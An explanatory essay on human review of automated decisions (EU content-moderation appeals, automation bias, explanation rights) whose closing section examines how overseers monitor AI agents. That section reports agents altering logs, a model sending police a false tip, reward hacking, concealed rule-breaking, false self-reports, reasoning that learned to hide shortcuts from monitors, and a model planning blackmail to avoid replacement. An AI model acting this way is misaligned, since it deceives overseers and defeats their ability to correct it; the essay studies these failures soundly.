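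Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users had challenged since the EU's Digital Services Act took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up the platforms' own filings, reports a higher share for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok, 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose how many succeeded.

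TikTok's filings suggest that complaints led it to reverse roughly 3% of its moderation actions. It reversed about 7.1 million decisions and reported about 259 million actions it took on its own initiative for breaches of its rules. The share rises to about 4% using the lower number of actions it reported to the database. The true share could be a little lower, because some complaints may have concerned posts that TikTok had left up.

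| First decisions | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all decisions reversed | Made by software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | Unknown |
| Nursing-facility denials, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | Unknown |
| HealthCare.gov claim denials, 2024 | 0.3% | 37% | 0.1% | Unknown |
| TikTok moderation, second half of 2025 | About 6% | 46% | About 3% | About 91% fully automated |

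People who report abuse may succeed less often on appeal than people who want their own posts restored. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the European Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites a test by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. HateAid reported illegal content and complained when platforms refused to act. Of these complaints, 24% succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

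Platforms can also make complaining harder. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission has provisionally found that Meta's appeals process makes it hard for users to explain why they disagree or send supporting evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. By Maynard's count, YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions in the second half of 2025 for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded. Some of those complaints were no doubt spam, but the risk of suspension could deter people with good cases.

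### Winning because the platform sent nothing

Very few disputes reach an independent body. Maynard counts 14,989 in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the cases they decided.

The records of one such body suggest otherwise. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) breaks down the 10,285 decisions that it made between April 2025 and March 2026:

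| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Default decision for the user, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |
| Centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |

The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could examine the content. Including default decisions, which go against platforms that don't send anything, would raise that figure to 88%. Maynard's 85.5% doesn't separate out default decisions, so much of it may reflect these failures to respond.

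People with suspended accounts got the least from the process. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review the content in fewer than 150. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content. YouTube told Courthouse News that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, though YouTube has since sent the Centre its first items.

A user who wins by default may still not get their account back, because the Centre's decisions are not binding. The Centre also doesn't get consistent information on whether platforms carry them out, though some platforms do. A Czech photographer edited a nude photograph to comply with the rules, then complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed it. The Centre disagreed with Facebook, which restored the picture in March 2026.

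### Why a reviewer may side with the software

Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that American policymakers increasingly treat a "human in the loop" as the default safeguard when governments use AI. Whether that person corrects wrong decisions depends partly on automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

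Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, researchers at the European Commission, tested human oversight of AI with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions after seeing recommendations from either a fair AI system or a biased one. They were willing to disagree with the software, following its recommendations in only 55% of cases, but they were no more likely to reject biased recommendations than fair ones. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. Using the fair system did reduce gender bias, whereas adding a human reviewer did not.

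In another experiment, medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 such assessments and whether each estimate fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. The experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38.

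Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 assessments, but this understates the problem. Experts could make this mistake only when they were initially right and the AI was wrong, and many of the assessments didn't meet those conditions. Time pressure didn't make these switches more common, but it did make the resulting estimates less accurate.

In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked labels that they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to fix a wrong label if fixing it took extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which appears to report the same experiment, found that people who disliked AI were more accurate overall than people who liked it. They missed fewer wrong labels, though they also changed more labels that were right.

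Other studies have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the result and earned more by working quickly. The four that didn't find it all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. When studies did find bias among experts doing realistic work, it was much weaker. A loan officer who knows her field may therefore show less bias than most of the experiments suggest, unless her employer also pays her to work quickly.

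### Does human oversight make bad software acceptable?

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that such policies can do harm. In his view, people mostly can't do what the policies ask, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong about a particular case, but the promise of oversight still makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial software. Officials can tell critics that a person makes the final decision, and if something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can both blame that person.

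The court in the Loomis case also relied on judges to keep risk scores in check, but it didn't ask for evidence that judges could recognise a wrong score.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human oversight it relied on would work. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

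Green's first claim is too sweeping, because experts seem to do much better on familiar tasks. But his proposal doesn't depend on that claim. If reviewers at a benefits agency do catch errors, the agency can show it by testing them on cases with known answers and publishing the results. The proposal's weakness is that voters may approve bad software, especially if it mostly affects people they don't sympathise with.

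### What a reviewer needs

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes clarity about the role among its principles for real oversight, meaning that reviewers must know they are allowed to override the software. Together with the experiments, its principles suggest five conditions for a real review:

1. Authority. The reviewer can change the result without asking the person who made the original decision.
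2. Time. TikTok has about 3,700 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. If they had done nothing in the second half of 2025 except decide its 15.4 million complaints, each would have handled about 33 every working day, or one every 15 minutes. They also had other work to do.
3. Independent information. If a bank employee rereads the file of the woman with a stranger's default, he will see the same default that the software saw. He needs to hear from her, or check with the lender that reported it.
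4. Competence. The reviewer understands both the subject and the software's usual mistakes. Training can include cases where the software is known to be wrong.
5. No penalty for disagreeing. An employee who must close 60 files a day will learn to agree with the software if each disagreement takes an extra half-hour to write up.

A reviewer could also write down her own judgement before seeing the software's answer. This may help, but it isn't enough by itself, because the tumour experts did that and still gave up 38 correct answers.

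### Uber's reviewers in court

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's human reviewers had done more than approve its software's results. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after the software found signs of fraud. Uber said a specialist team of employees had investigated before it dismissed anyone, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

The appeal court, however, held that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not established what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and it had dismissed the drivers without a conversation in which they could respond. The court therefore treated the dismissals as solely automated decisions under the EU's privacy law and ordered Uber to explain them. In related rulings on the same day, it ordered Uber and a rival platform, Ola, to tell drivers more about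 how software profiled them and made decisions about them.

Uber had to supply the evidence, as companies would under Colorado's draft rules. A company that wants a court to recognise its human review now has reason to record who looked at each case, what they saw and how often they disagreed with the software.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act tries to create the conditions for real review before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As *Better together* explains, overseers must be able to understand and respond to anomalies in a system's output, which may include unfair results. The company that develops the system has to design it so that overseers can:

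1. understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
2. stay aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
5. stop it safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it, and must support them. The EU has delayed the duties in both articles until December 2027 for uses such as employment and education.

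These rules cover authority and competence well, but they don't set a minimum time for each case or specifically protect an employee who often disagrees with the software. Article 14 also calls for awareness of automation bias, but a reviewer can know about the bias and still have it. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, and Green would demand that evidence before an agency used the system.

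### Do rare appeals keep decision-makers careful?

Appeals could prevent more errors than they correct. An insurer that expects to lose on appeal may make its initial decisions more carefully, and those better decisions would not show up in the appeal figures. The study of aid agencies found signs of this effect.

The strength of this effect should depend on how much a lost appeal costs. Suppose an insurer saves $1,000 whenever it wrongly refuses a treatment, and appeals reverse 8% of its wrong refusals, as in the invented lender's case. Out of 100 wrong refusals, it ends up paying for eight treatments and saves $92,000 on the rest. Each reversal would have to cost it another $11,500 ($92,000 ÷ 8) in fines, staff time or lost customers to cancel that gain. Insurers may not calculate this way, but if a reversal costs little more than the treatment, the threat of an appeal gives them little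 financial reason to be careful.

Appeals have not obviously improved insurers' initial decisions in Medicare Advantage. Insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials each year from 2019 to 2024, while the share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%. The reversal rate would probably have fallen if insurers had learned from lost appeals to stop issuing denials they couldn't defend. Insurers might have denied even more requests without appeals, and this can't be ruled out because there is no comparison group of insurers that patients can't challenge.

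There is better evidence that outside review makes insurers more careful once someone appeals. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid and marketplace plans don't have this automatic review, and their insurers reverse fewer denials. According to KFF, HHS OIG has suggested that the prospect of outside review leads Medicare Advantage insurers to check appealed denials more closely. The plans also differ in their patients and rules, so automatic review may not explain the whole gap. Even if it does, the closer checking helps only people who appeal.

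An appeal does more to correct an organisation's behaviour when someone uses the result to look for similar cases. The Australian government didn't do this after it lost Robodebt appeals. The search should be fairly easy for automated decisions, because software that applies a faulty rule to one person usually applies it to many others, and the organisation can look them up.

Regulators could also look for wrong denials. KFF reports that the US government has not so far used the marketplace data on denials to oversee insurers. HHS OIG found that 95% of appeals over nursing care succeeded. It recommended that the agency running Medicare collect data on every request, including the type of service and the contractor involved, and fix the faults in insurers' first reviews. The agency did not explicitly agree or disagree.

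## Who should hold the power to act on what is disclosed?

Finding everyone a faulty rule has hurt requires access to the records and the authority to act on what they show. Scholars disagree about who should have them. Some would equip each affected person to act for herself, while others would rely on experts and organised groups, or make officials defend their systems to the public.

### Explanations for people who act for themselves

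Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts with the individual. Her argument has four steps:

1. People have a strong interest in being able to act for themselves within institutions they can't realistically avoid. They need a say in the rules, a way to work out how to meet them, and a way to challenge mistakes. Vredenburgh calls these abilities "informed self-advocacy".
2. Secret or very complicated rules threaten these abilities, whether software or officials apply them.
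3. Explanations protect the abilities better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

She expects an institution to state its rule in general terms, give the main reasons for it, and tell people what usually helps them meet it, but not to describe every calculation. A bank might write that it counts defaults from the past six years because older ones predict little, and that borrowers who keep their debts below a third of their income usually repay.

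Vredenburgh defends the third step with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination. The family managed this with one piece of evidence and no explanation, but Vredenburgh argues that most people have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't have recognised possible discrimination in a test score. They would have needed to know why the employers thought the test was relevant.

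But someone without a lawyer may also struggle to use the employers' reasons once she has them. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, call it a "transparency fallacy" to rely on individual rights to explanation to give people control of these systems. They argue that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such rights. They compare explanations to online consent, which people routinely give to policies they haven't read, but think explanations could be worse in one respect, because they may be too uninformative to help even a person with plenty of time and skill.

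Some harms also barely show up in any single case. Edwards and Veale describe a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who searched for 2,184 names associated with different racial groups. On one of the two websites she tested, a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest record. A person who saw one such advert could ignore it, and would find it hard to argue that it had significantly affected her, as EU law requires. Only someone who compared many searches could see the pattern.

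Vredenburgh would address the problem of time and money by giving people free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices that they had failed to cooperate, but no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing. An advocate could explain such a notice, help with the appeal, and spot the same fault in other clients' cases.

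This might cost less than it sounds. The invented lender wrongly refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applicants and reverses 80% of the wrong refusals that people appeal. If free advice raised the share of wrongly refused people who appeal from 10% to 50%, the lender would correct 800 errors instead of 160. Giving all 10,000 applicants an hour of advice each would take about six full-time advisers, each working 1,700 hours a year. Who employs the advisers is a harder problem. A caseworker usually works for the agency whose decisions she would have to question, whereas a union representative, another of Vredenburgh's examples, does not work for the employer.

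Vredenburgh accepts that people can't use an explanation to overturn a refusal of benefits unless there is also an appeals process. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and reject a general right to explanation. They argue that such a right is usually superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than some other measure at securing the same advantages. Sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right.

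The case of the woman with the merged credit file partly supports them, since seeing her data would help her more than an explanation of the bank's rules. Explanations matter more when the data is correct and the rule is bad. Some employers use credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, a practice Vredenburgh considers doubtful. An applicant who knows only that her credit score counted against her can't easily challenge that assumption, because she doesn't know the employer has made it.

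### Who will read what an organisation publishes?

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that openness can't make anyone accountable without a "critical audience", meaning people able and willing to examine what an organisation publishes. One of their examples is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. Anyone could inspect it, but its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people were less inclined to contest the results because the model was open. This is only the developers' impression, but it is plausible, since people may assume that somebody else has already checked.

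Finding a suitable audience is difficult too. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, another British government model. The office was well qualified because it used the same type of simulation, but this also made it unlikely to question whether that type was suitable. Even one of Pensim2's developers didn't know how colleagues had arrived at some of its parameters. Kemper and Kolkman add that experts are scarce and that an organisation may replace a model before anyone has finished studying it.

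Even an expert audience needs leverage, or an ally who has it. The Houston teachers' union had a legal claim, and the Ugandan newspapers had readers who could complain to senior officials, but New York's state auditors could only recommend changes to the city. People who are refused loans seldom know one another and have no union to provide expertise or leverage.

### What vendors tell public buyers

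A city buying software has leverage that a refused applicant lacks, because it can decline to sign the contract. It can also question the vendor first. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how vendors answer such questions. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American state and local governments, asks vendors to complete a "FactSheet" with 23 open questions about their product, and more than 300 public bodies have used the form. The researchers interviewed 19 vendors and officials and scored 39 completed forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3.

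Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on this. 22 forms got the lowest score on training data, ten got a 2 and only seven got a 3. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without saying of what. 21 forms contained no performance results, though 18 of these mentioned a performance measure. None of the reported results came from a publicly available dataset, so a buyer couldn't easily compare products.

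A buyer may learn little even from a number. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose a city's chatbot had that accuracy and answered 1,000 questions from residents a day. It would get about 100 wrong, but the city wouldn't know whether the errors concerned library opening hours or the deadline for contesting an eviction.

Vendors gave Kuehnert and colleagues understandable reasons for holding back. Public records laws could let competitors see their answers. Many build on another company's model and don't know what data that company used. Several treated the form mainly as advertising, and some buyers encouraged this. One official cared only about how a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

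The researchers conclude that the form is useful for starting a conversation but can't replace independent audits, pilots and testing. A city could, for example, have the vendor run its software on 500 old permit applications and compare the results with the decisions experienced staff now consider correct. It should do this before signing, because a product becomes harder to refuse once a department has organised its work around it. The low scores don't show that the products were bad, because the researchers assessed the forms, not the software.

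Even a well-informed buyer may not protect the people its software affects. Houston's school district bought software that scored its teachers, then used the scores without checking them. Any errors hurt the teachers, so the district had less reason to look for mistakes.

### Should officials have to justify the whole system?

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that when governments use AI, the usual explanations leave citizens dependent on others, and that counterfactual explanations make them dependent on the state. She imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they must change to get their child back, such as giving up alcohol, having mental health treatment or moving home. If the advice is correct, it gives the parents the power to recover their child. But they can't question it and can hardly ignore it, so the state gains power over how they live.

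Technical disclosure makes citizens depend on experts, who often work for the companies that built the software. Experts decide what to explain and what counts as bias, and they may disagree. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has been unusually open about the software that helps its staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. It published much of its data and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the software is racially biased or biased against the poor, and no democratic process has addressed the dispute.

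Pamuk's alternative is a "system-level justification". Officials would have to defend three things in public:

1. the goal they set for the system;
2. how they trained it to meet that goal, and how well it does so;
3. who gains and who loses from its use.

The public would judge this defence by standards it sets through politics, and could press for changes through hearings, legislatures or protests. Pamuk's main premise is that such software distributes benefits and burdens in new ways rather than just applying existing rules, so officials should defend it as they would a new budget or welfare rule. That seems right for Idaho's care budgets, where a formula decided how much help people got, but less convincing for software that only checks whether a form has a signature.

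Pamuk's best example is the British government's use of an algorithm to set A-level grades in 2020, after the pandemic stopped the exams. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. According to Pamuk, the algorithm broke no law. But the government had explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to those of past years, so the public could connect these choices to the unfair results. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

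The students might have protested without any official justification. They knew what grades they had expected, received their results together and had classmates in the same position. People turned down by different banks in different weeks have none of these advantages, so officials' explanations may rarely lead to such protests.

Political judgement also offers little protection to people whom voters dislike or ignore. Pamuk discusses "Catch and Revoke", an American policy announced in March 2025 that uses AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. She wants officials to say how they define such support, and how they weigh wrongly revoking a visa against missing a real sympathiser. But foreign students can't vote in American elections, and a majority of voters might hear the officials' answers and approve of the policy. The students would therefore still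 need the courts, which Pamuk intends political accountability to supplement. She also concedes that her proposal depends on an engaged, critical audience and effective ways to sanction officials.

A public defence of credit scoring would not remove a stranger's default from one woman's file either. Conversely, Smith (2025) points out in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* that an explanation of one refused benefit may reveal nothing about biased data or a vendor's commercial interests. The power to act therefore has to be divided. The woman should be able to correct her own record, because she knows which debts are hers. A regulator or union that can compare many cases should be able to demand the records and force changes to faulty practices, while elected bodies should decide what the system is for. Edwards and Veale (2018) propose a similar mixture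 in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, which would keep individual rights but add impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf.

### A perfect decision that nobody can overturn

So far, the main reason to give people power over decisions has been that decisions are often wrong. But suppose a city ranks families for public housing with software that never makes a mistake. Anyone can read the rule and get a clear explanation of their place, and the officials who run the system want only to help. But the law allows no appeal, and no resident, court or city council can change the ranking or the rule. A family in 40th place understands why it is there and can find no fault. Does the family have anything to complain about?

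The philosopher Philip Pettit's work suggests that it does. He understands freedom as "non-domination", meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in a person's choices. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026) and in remarks to the magazine Persuasion, he describes the Roman idea that having a master makes a person unfree, even if the master is kind and gives them a lot of latitude. A family waiting for a home is far freer than a slave, but Pettit thinks any domination reduces freedom to some extent. The officials treat the family well because they choose to, and nobody could stop them if they changed their minds. Explaining the ranking doesn't change that, because a master who explains his orders still has uncontrolled power over the slave.

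This doesn't mean that every family must be able to overturn its own ranking, since somebody has to have the last word, as a supreme court does. Pettit has two tests for whether people are free. They pass the "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, and the "tough-luck test" if they can put an unwelcome public decision down to bad luck rather than to someone else's power over them. If residents shared control of the housing rule and could replace the officials, the family in 40th place could reasonably call its position tough luck.

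The case becomes harder if the officials can't change the system either. The family then doesn't depend on the officials' goodwill, and it is unclear who is dominating the family, except perhaps whoever made the system unchangeable. But the residents still have no control, because the rule wouldn't change even if they came to think that disabled people should move up the list. Vredenburgh could also object, because the residents have no say in the rule.

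The power to intervene is a form of insurance, since nobody can know in advance that software will stay accurate or that officials will stay kind. For any real system, that is enough to justify it, despite a serious argument against it. If the ranking is always right, a review can only make it worse. Reviewers who wrongly changed 1% of 10,000 rankings would then harm some families to prevent an abuse that never happens.

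It doesn't settle the imagined case. Because the software there is perfect by definition, the family has a complaint only if being at someone's mercy is bad in itself. Critics of Pettit object that almost anyone could interfere with a neighbour, so no society could get rid of all such power. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who sympathises with much of Pettit's approach, also questions whether non-domination should count for so much in deciding what the state owes its citizens.

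### Reasons as a form of respect

People may also be owed reasons that give them no power. Suppose a dying man asks why a hospital gave the only available liver to another patient. The answer can't save him, but a doctor who refused to give it would wrong him. Giving him the reasons treats him as a person who can judge what others do to him.

Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., whom Vredenburgh quotes, seems to make a similar demand. The city had dismissed some of her colleagues because of scores from a model that nobody could explain to them. Bax asked how the city could justify judging people by such a measure. She was asking it to defend its conduct, not to advise teachers on getting a better score.

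If respect is the aim, it matters who gives the reasons. Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that people want something from automated systems that may be difficult or impossible to get from them. Software can report which factors led to a score, but it may have no reasons of the kind people give each other. The people who chose the software do have reasons. They can say why they trust it and which errors they are prepared to accept, and a letter that a program writes to meet a legal deadline is a poor substitute for that explanation.

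This argument supports a duty to explain a decision even when the explanation changes nothing, which is more than Karlan and Kugelberg would allow. But it does not remove the need for a right to challenge the decision. If the dying man noticed that the hospital had recorded the wrong blood group, a doctor who explained everything and then refused to listen would be showing him little respect.

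## Can overseers see what advanced AI systems are doing?

An agency with full authority over an AI system can still correct only the mistakes it knows about. Lending software gives one result per application, which an employee can compare with the applicant's file. Advanced AI systems are harder to follow. These are general-purpose models or agents that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, often faster than people can check.

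Suppose a credit agency has an AI agent investigate disputed files. The woman with a stranger's default on her record writes in, and ten minutes later the agent reports that the lender has confirmed the debt as hers. A supervisor who doubts this could look at the log of the agent's actions, the reasoning it wrote while it worked, the computations inside the model, or the results of its developer's tests. He should ask four things about each:

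1. Is it faithful? If the log lists an email to the lender, the agent must really have sent one.
2. Is it complete? The lender's reply, if there was one, should be there too.
3. Is it timely? The supervisor needs the evidence before the agency rejects the woman's complaint.
4. Is it understandable? Ten thousand lines of log are no help to a supervisor who can't find the line that matters.

### What a log can show

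A log lists the files an agent opened, the commands it ran and the messages it sent. The software around the model normally writes the log, so the log doesn't depend on the model's own account of its work. In the credit example, the log should show whether the lender ever replied.

Logs are less trustworthy if the agent can edit them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling a transcript (the full record of what a model read, wrote and did). A company can reduce this risk by keeping the log where the agent has no permission to write.

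Even an accurate log may not show why an agent did something. For example, if an agent working on one woman's case opened the file of another woman with a similar name, it may have confused the two names, or it may have been checking whether the agency had confused them.

### A false tip that took 72 days to find

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that the company's models should not have taken on real websites and servers. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model, had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby. The website gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude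 Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

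The police called the delay in telling them about Claude's false tip "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so a duty to report incidents immediately would have saved at most nine days. The police also missed the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in their own records only after Anthropic contacted them. Their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police didn't explain why, so we can't assume that the next false tip would also go to spam.

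Anthropic could quote the model's words from the record months later, but nobody had looked at it in time. A simple check for broken rules might also have missed the tip, because Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A reviewer would have had to recognise that an invented witness statement was harmful even though no instruction mentioned one.

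### Why written reasoning is useful

Many current models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Unlike a log, this text can show an overseer what a model is about to do and why.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this on coding tasks with models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They looked for "reward hacking", in which a model earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, for example by changing the tests its program has to pass. A second model read the reasoning to find such shortcuts. This could work far better than watching only actions and outputs, and it worked even when the second model, GPT-4o, was weaker than the one it was monitoring. That is encouraging because overseers may often have to check a system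 more capable than any they trust.

A model's reasoning can also show what it leaves out of its answer. In *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 received an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its reasoning, the agent identified the rule that applied and a way to comply, but it broke the rule and concealed this from the user. Someone who saw only the answer would have thought the agent was working normally. This example of one agent in one situation doesn't show how often agents do this.

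*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and research institutes, gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning should be informative. First, current models have to work through hard enough tasks in text, because the text serves as their working memory. It would therefore be difficult for a model to plan a complicated fraud while keeping the whole plan out of its reasoning. Second, models tend to write down what they are doing even when they don't need to, though training could change this habit.

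The argument from working memory is the stronger of the two, but it applies only to difficult tasks. Sending a false tip or telling a supervisor that a lender has confirmed a debt takes no elaborate planning. Korbak and colleagues accept that monitors will miss some misbehaviour, and recommend reading the reasoning alongside other safety measures. They also want developers to measure how well monitoring works and consider the results when deciding how to train a model.

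### How often does the reasoning leave out what mattered?

Written reasoning is faithful if it reports what drove the answer. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to detect the behaviour they are worried about. Reasoning can be monitorable without being entirely faithful. For example, if an agent writes that it will skip an email to a lender, a supervisor can detect the plan even if the stated reason is wrong.

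Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Overseers therefore can't conclude that a factor had no influence just because a model's reasoning doesn't mention it. The results don't show that a model could hide a long plan, because both models are now old and using a hint takes very little working memory.

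*why do models task game*, which mainly studies the newer model DeepSeek v4 Pro, finds a similar problem when models misreport their own work. Their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive. A typical line is "Let me summarize what I've done", followed by a false summary. It is unclear whether the models intend to deceive or have a habit that happens to produce false reports. Across many models, those that cheated more on tasks also tended to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, which is weak evidence for a general habit.

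In the credit example, the supervisor would learn nothing from such a line, but he could compare the agent's report with its log and see that no reply had arrived. An overseer with both kinds of evidence can catch some failures that one kind alone would not reveal.

### Google's accidental penalty

Developers who find misconduct in a model's reasoning may want to train it away, but this can make the reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

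| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem had apparently grown, but an overseer who only counted mentions would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts on a set of tasks at the start, about 11 of them silently. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, the model would take 126 on the same tasks at the end, about 46 of them silently (126 × 0.364 ≈ 46). Even someone who read all of the reasoning would then miss about four times as many shortcuts as before.

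Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so a model that loses points for discussing a shortcut can score higher either by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without discussing it. In a comparable run, after Google stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions.

The affected run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so a monitor would have caught many of them. But Baker and colleagues had found the same pattern in their own experiments, where light training against bad reasoning improved the models' behaviour, while heavier training taught them to hide their intentions and keep cheating. They suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some possible improvement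 in behaviour so that the reasoning stays informative. Google likewise doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A lender can deliberately design a model so that the tools used to explain it give misleading results, but Google's model became harder to read by accident.

A developer can create this pressure without penalising the reasoning directly. If it trains ten versions of a model, reads their reasoning and releases the one with the fewest worrying passages, it may have picked the best-behaved version or the one that wrote least about its misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues also warn that future models might reason more in numbers and less in words, leaving a monitor with much less to read.

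It is therefore safest to treat written reasoning as a reason to investigate. If the credit agency reads that its agent plans to skip the email to the lender, it should find out why, fix the cause, and then check the agent's actions to see whether the fix worked. If it checks only whether the agent has stopped writing such things, it may miss that the agent still skips the email.

### Looking inside the model

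A model produces text through an enormous number of calculations, which its developer can record. That record must contain whatever drove the answer, but a supervisor can't read it directly. Researchers in a field called interpretability look for patterns in the numbers that correspond to something people can understand.

Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that Anthropic's researchers found a pattern they labelled "desperation" in an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pattern grew stronger when the model was under pressure, and it made blackmail and cheating more likely. In one test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. After learning that the company would soon replace it and that an executive was having an affair, it drafted a plan to use the affair as blackmail.

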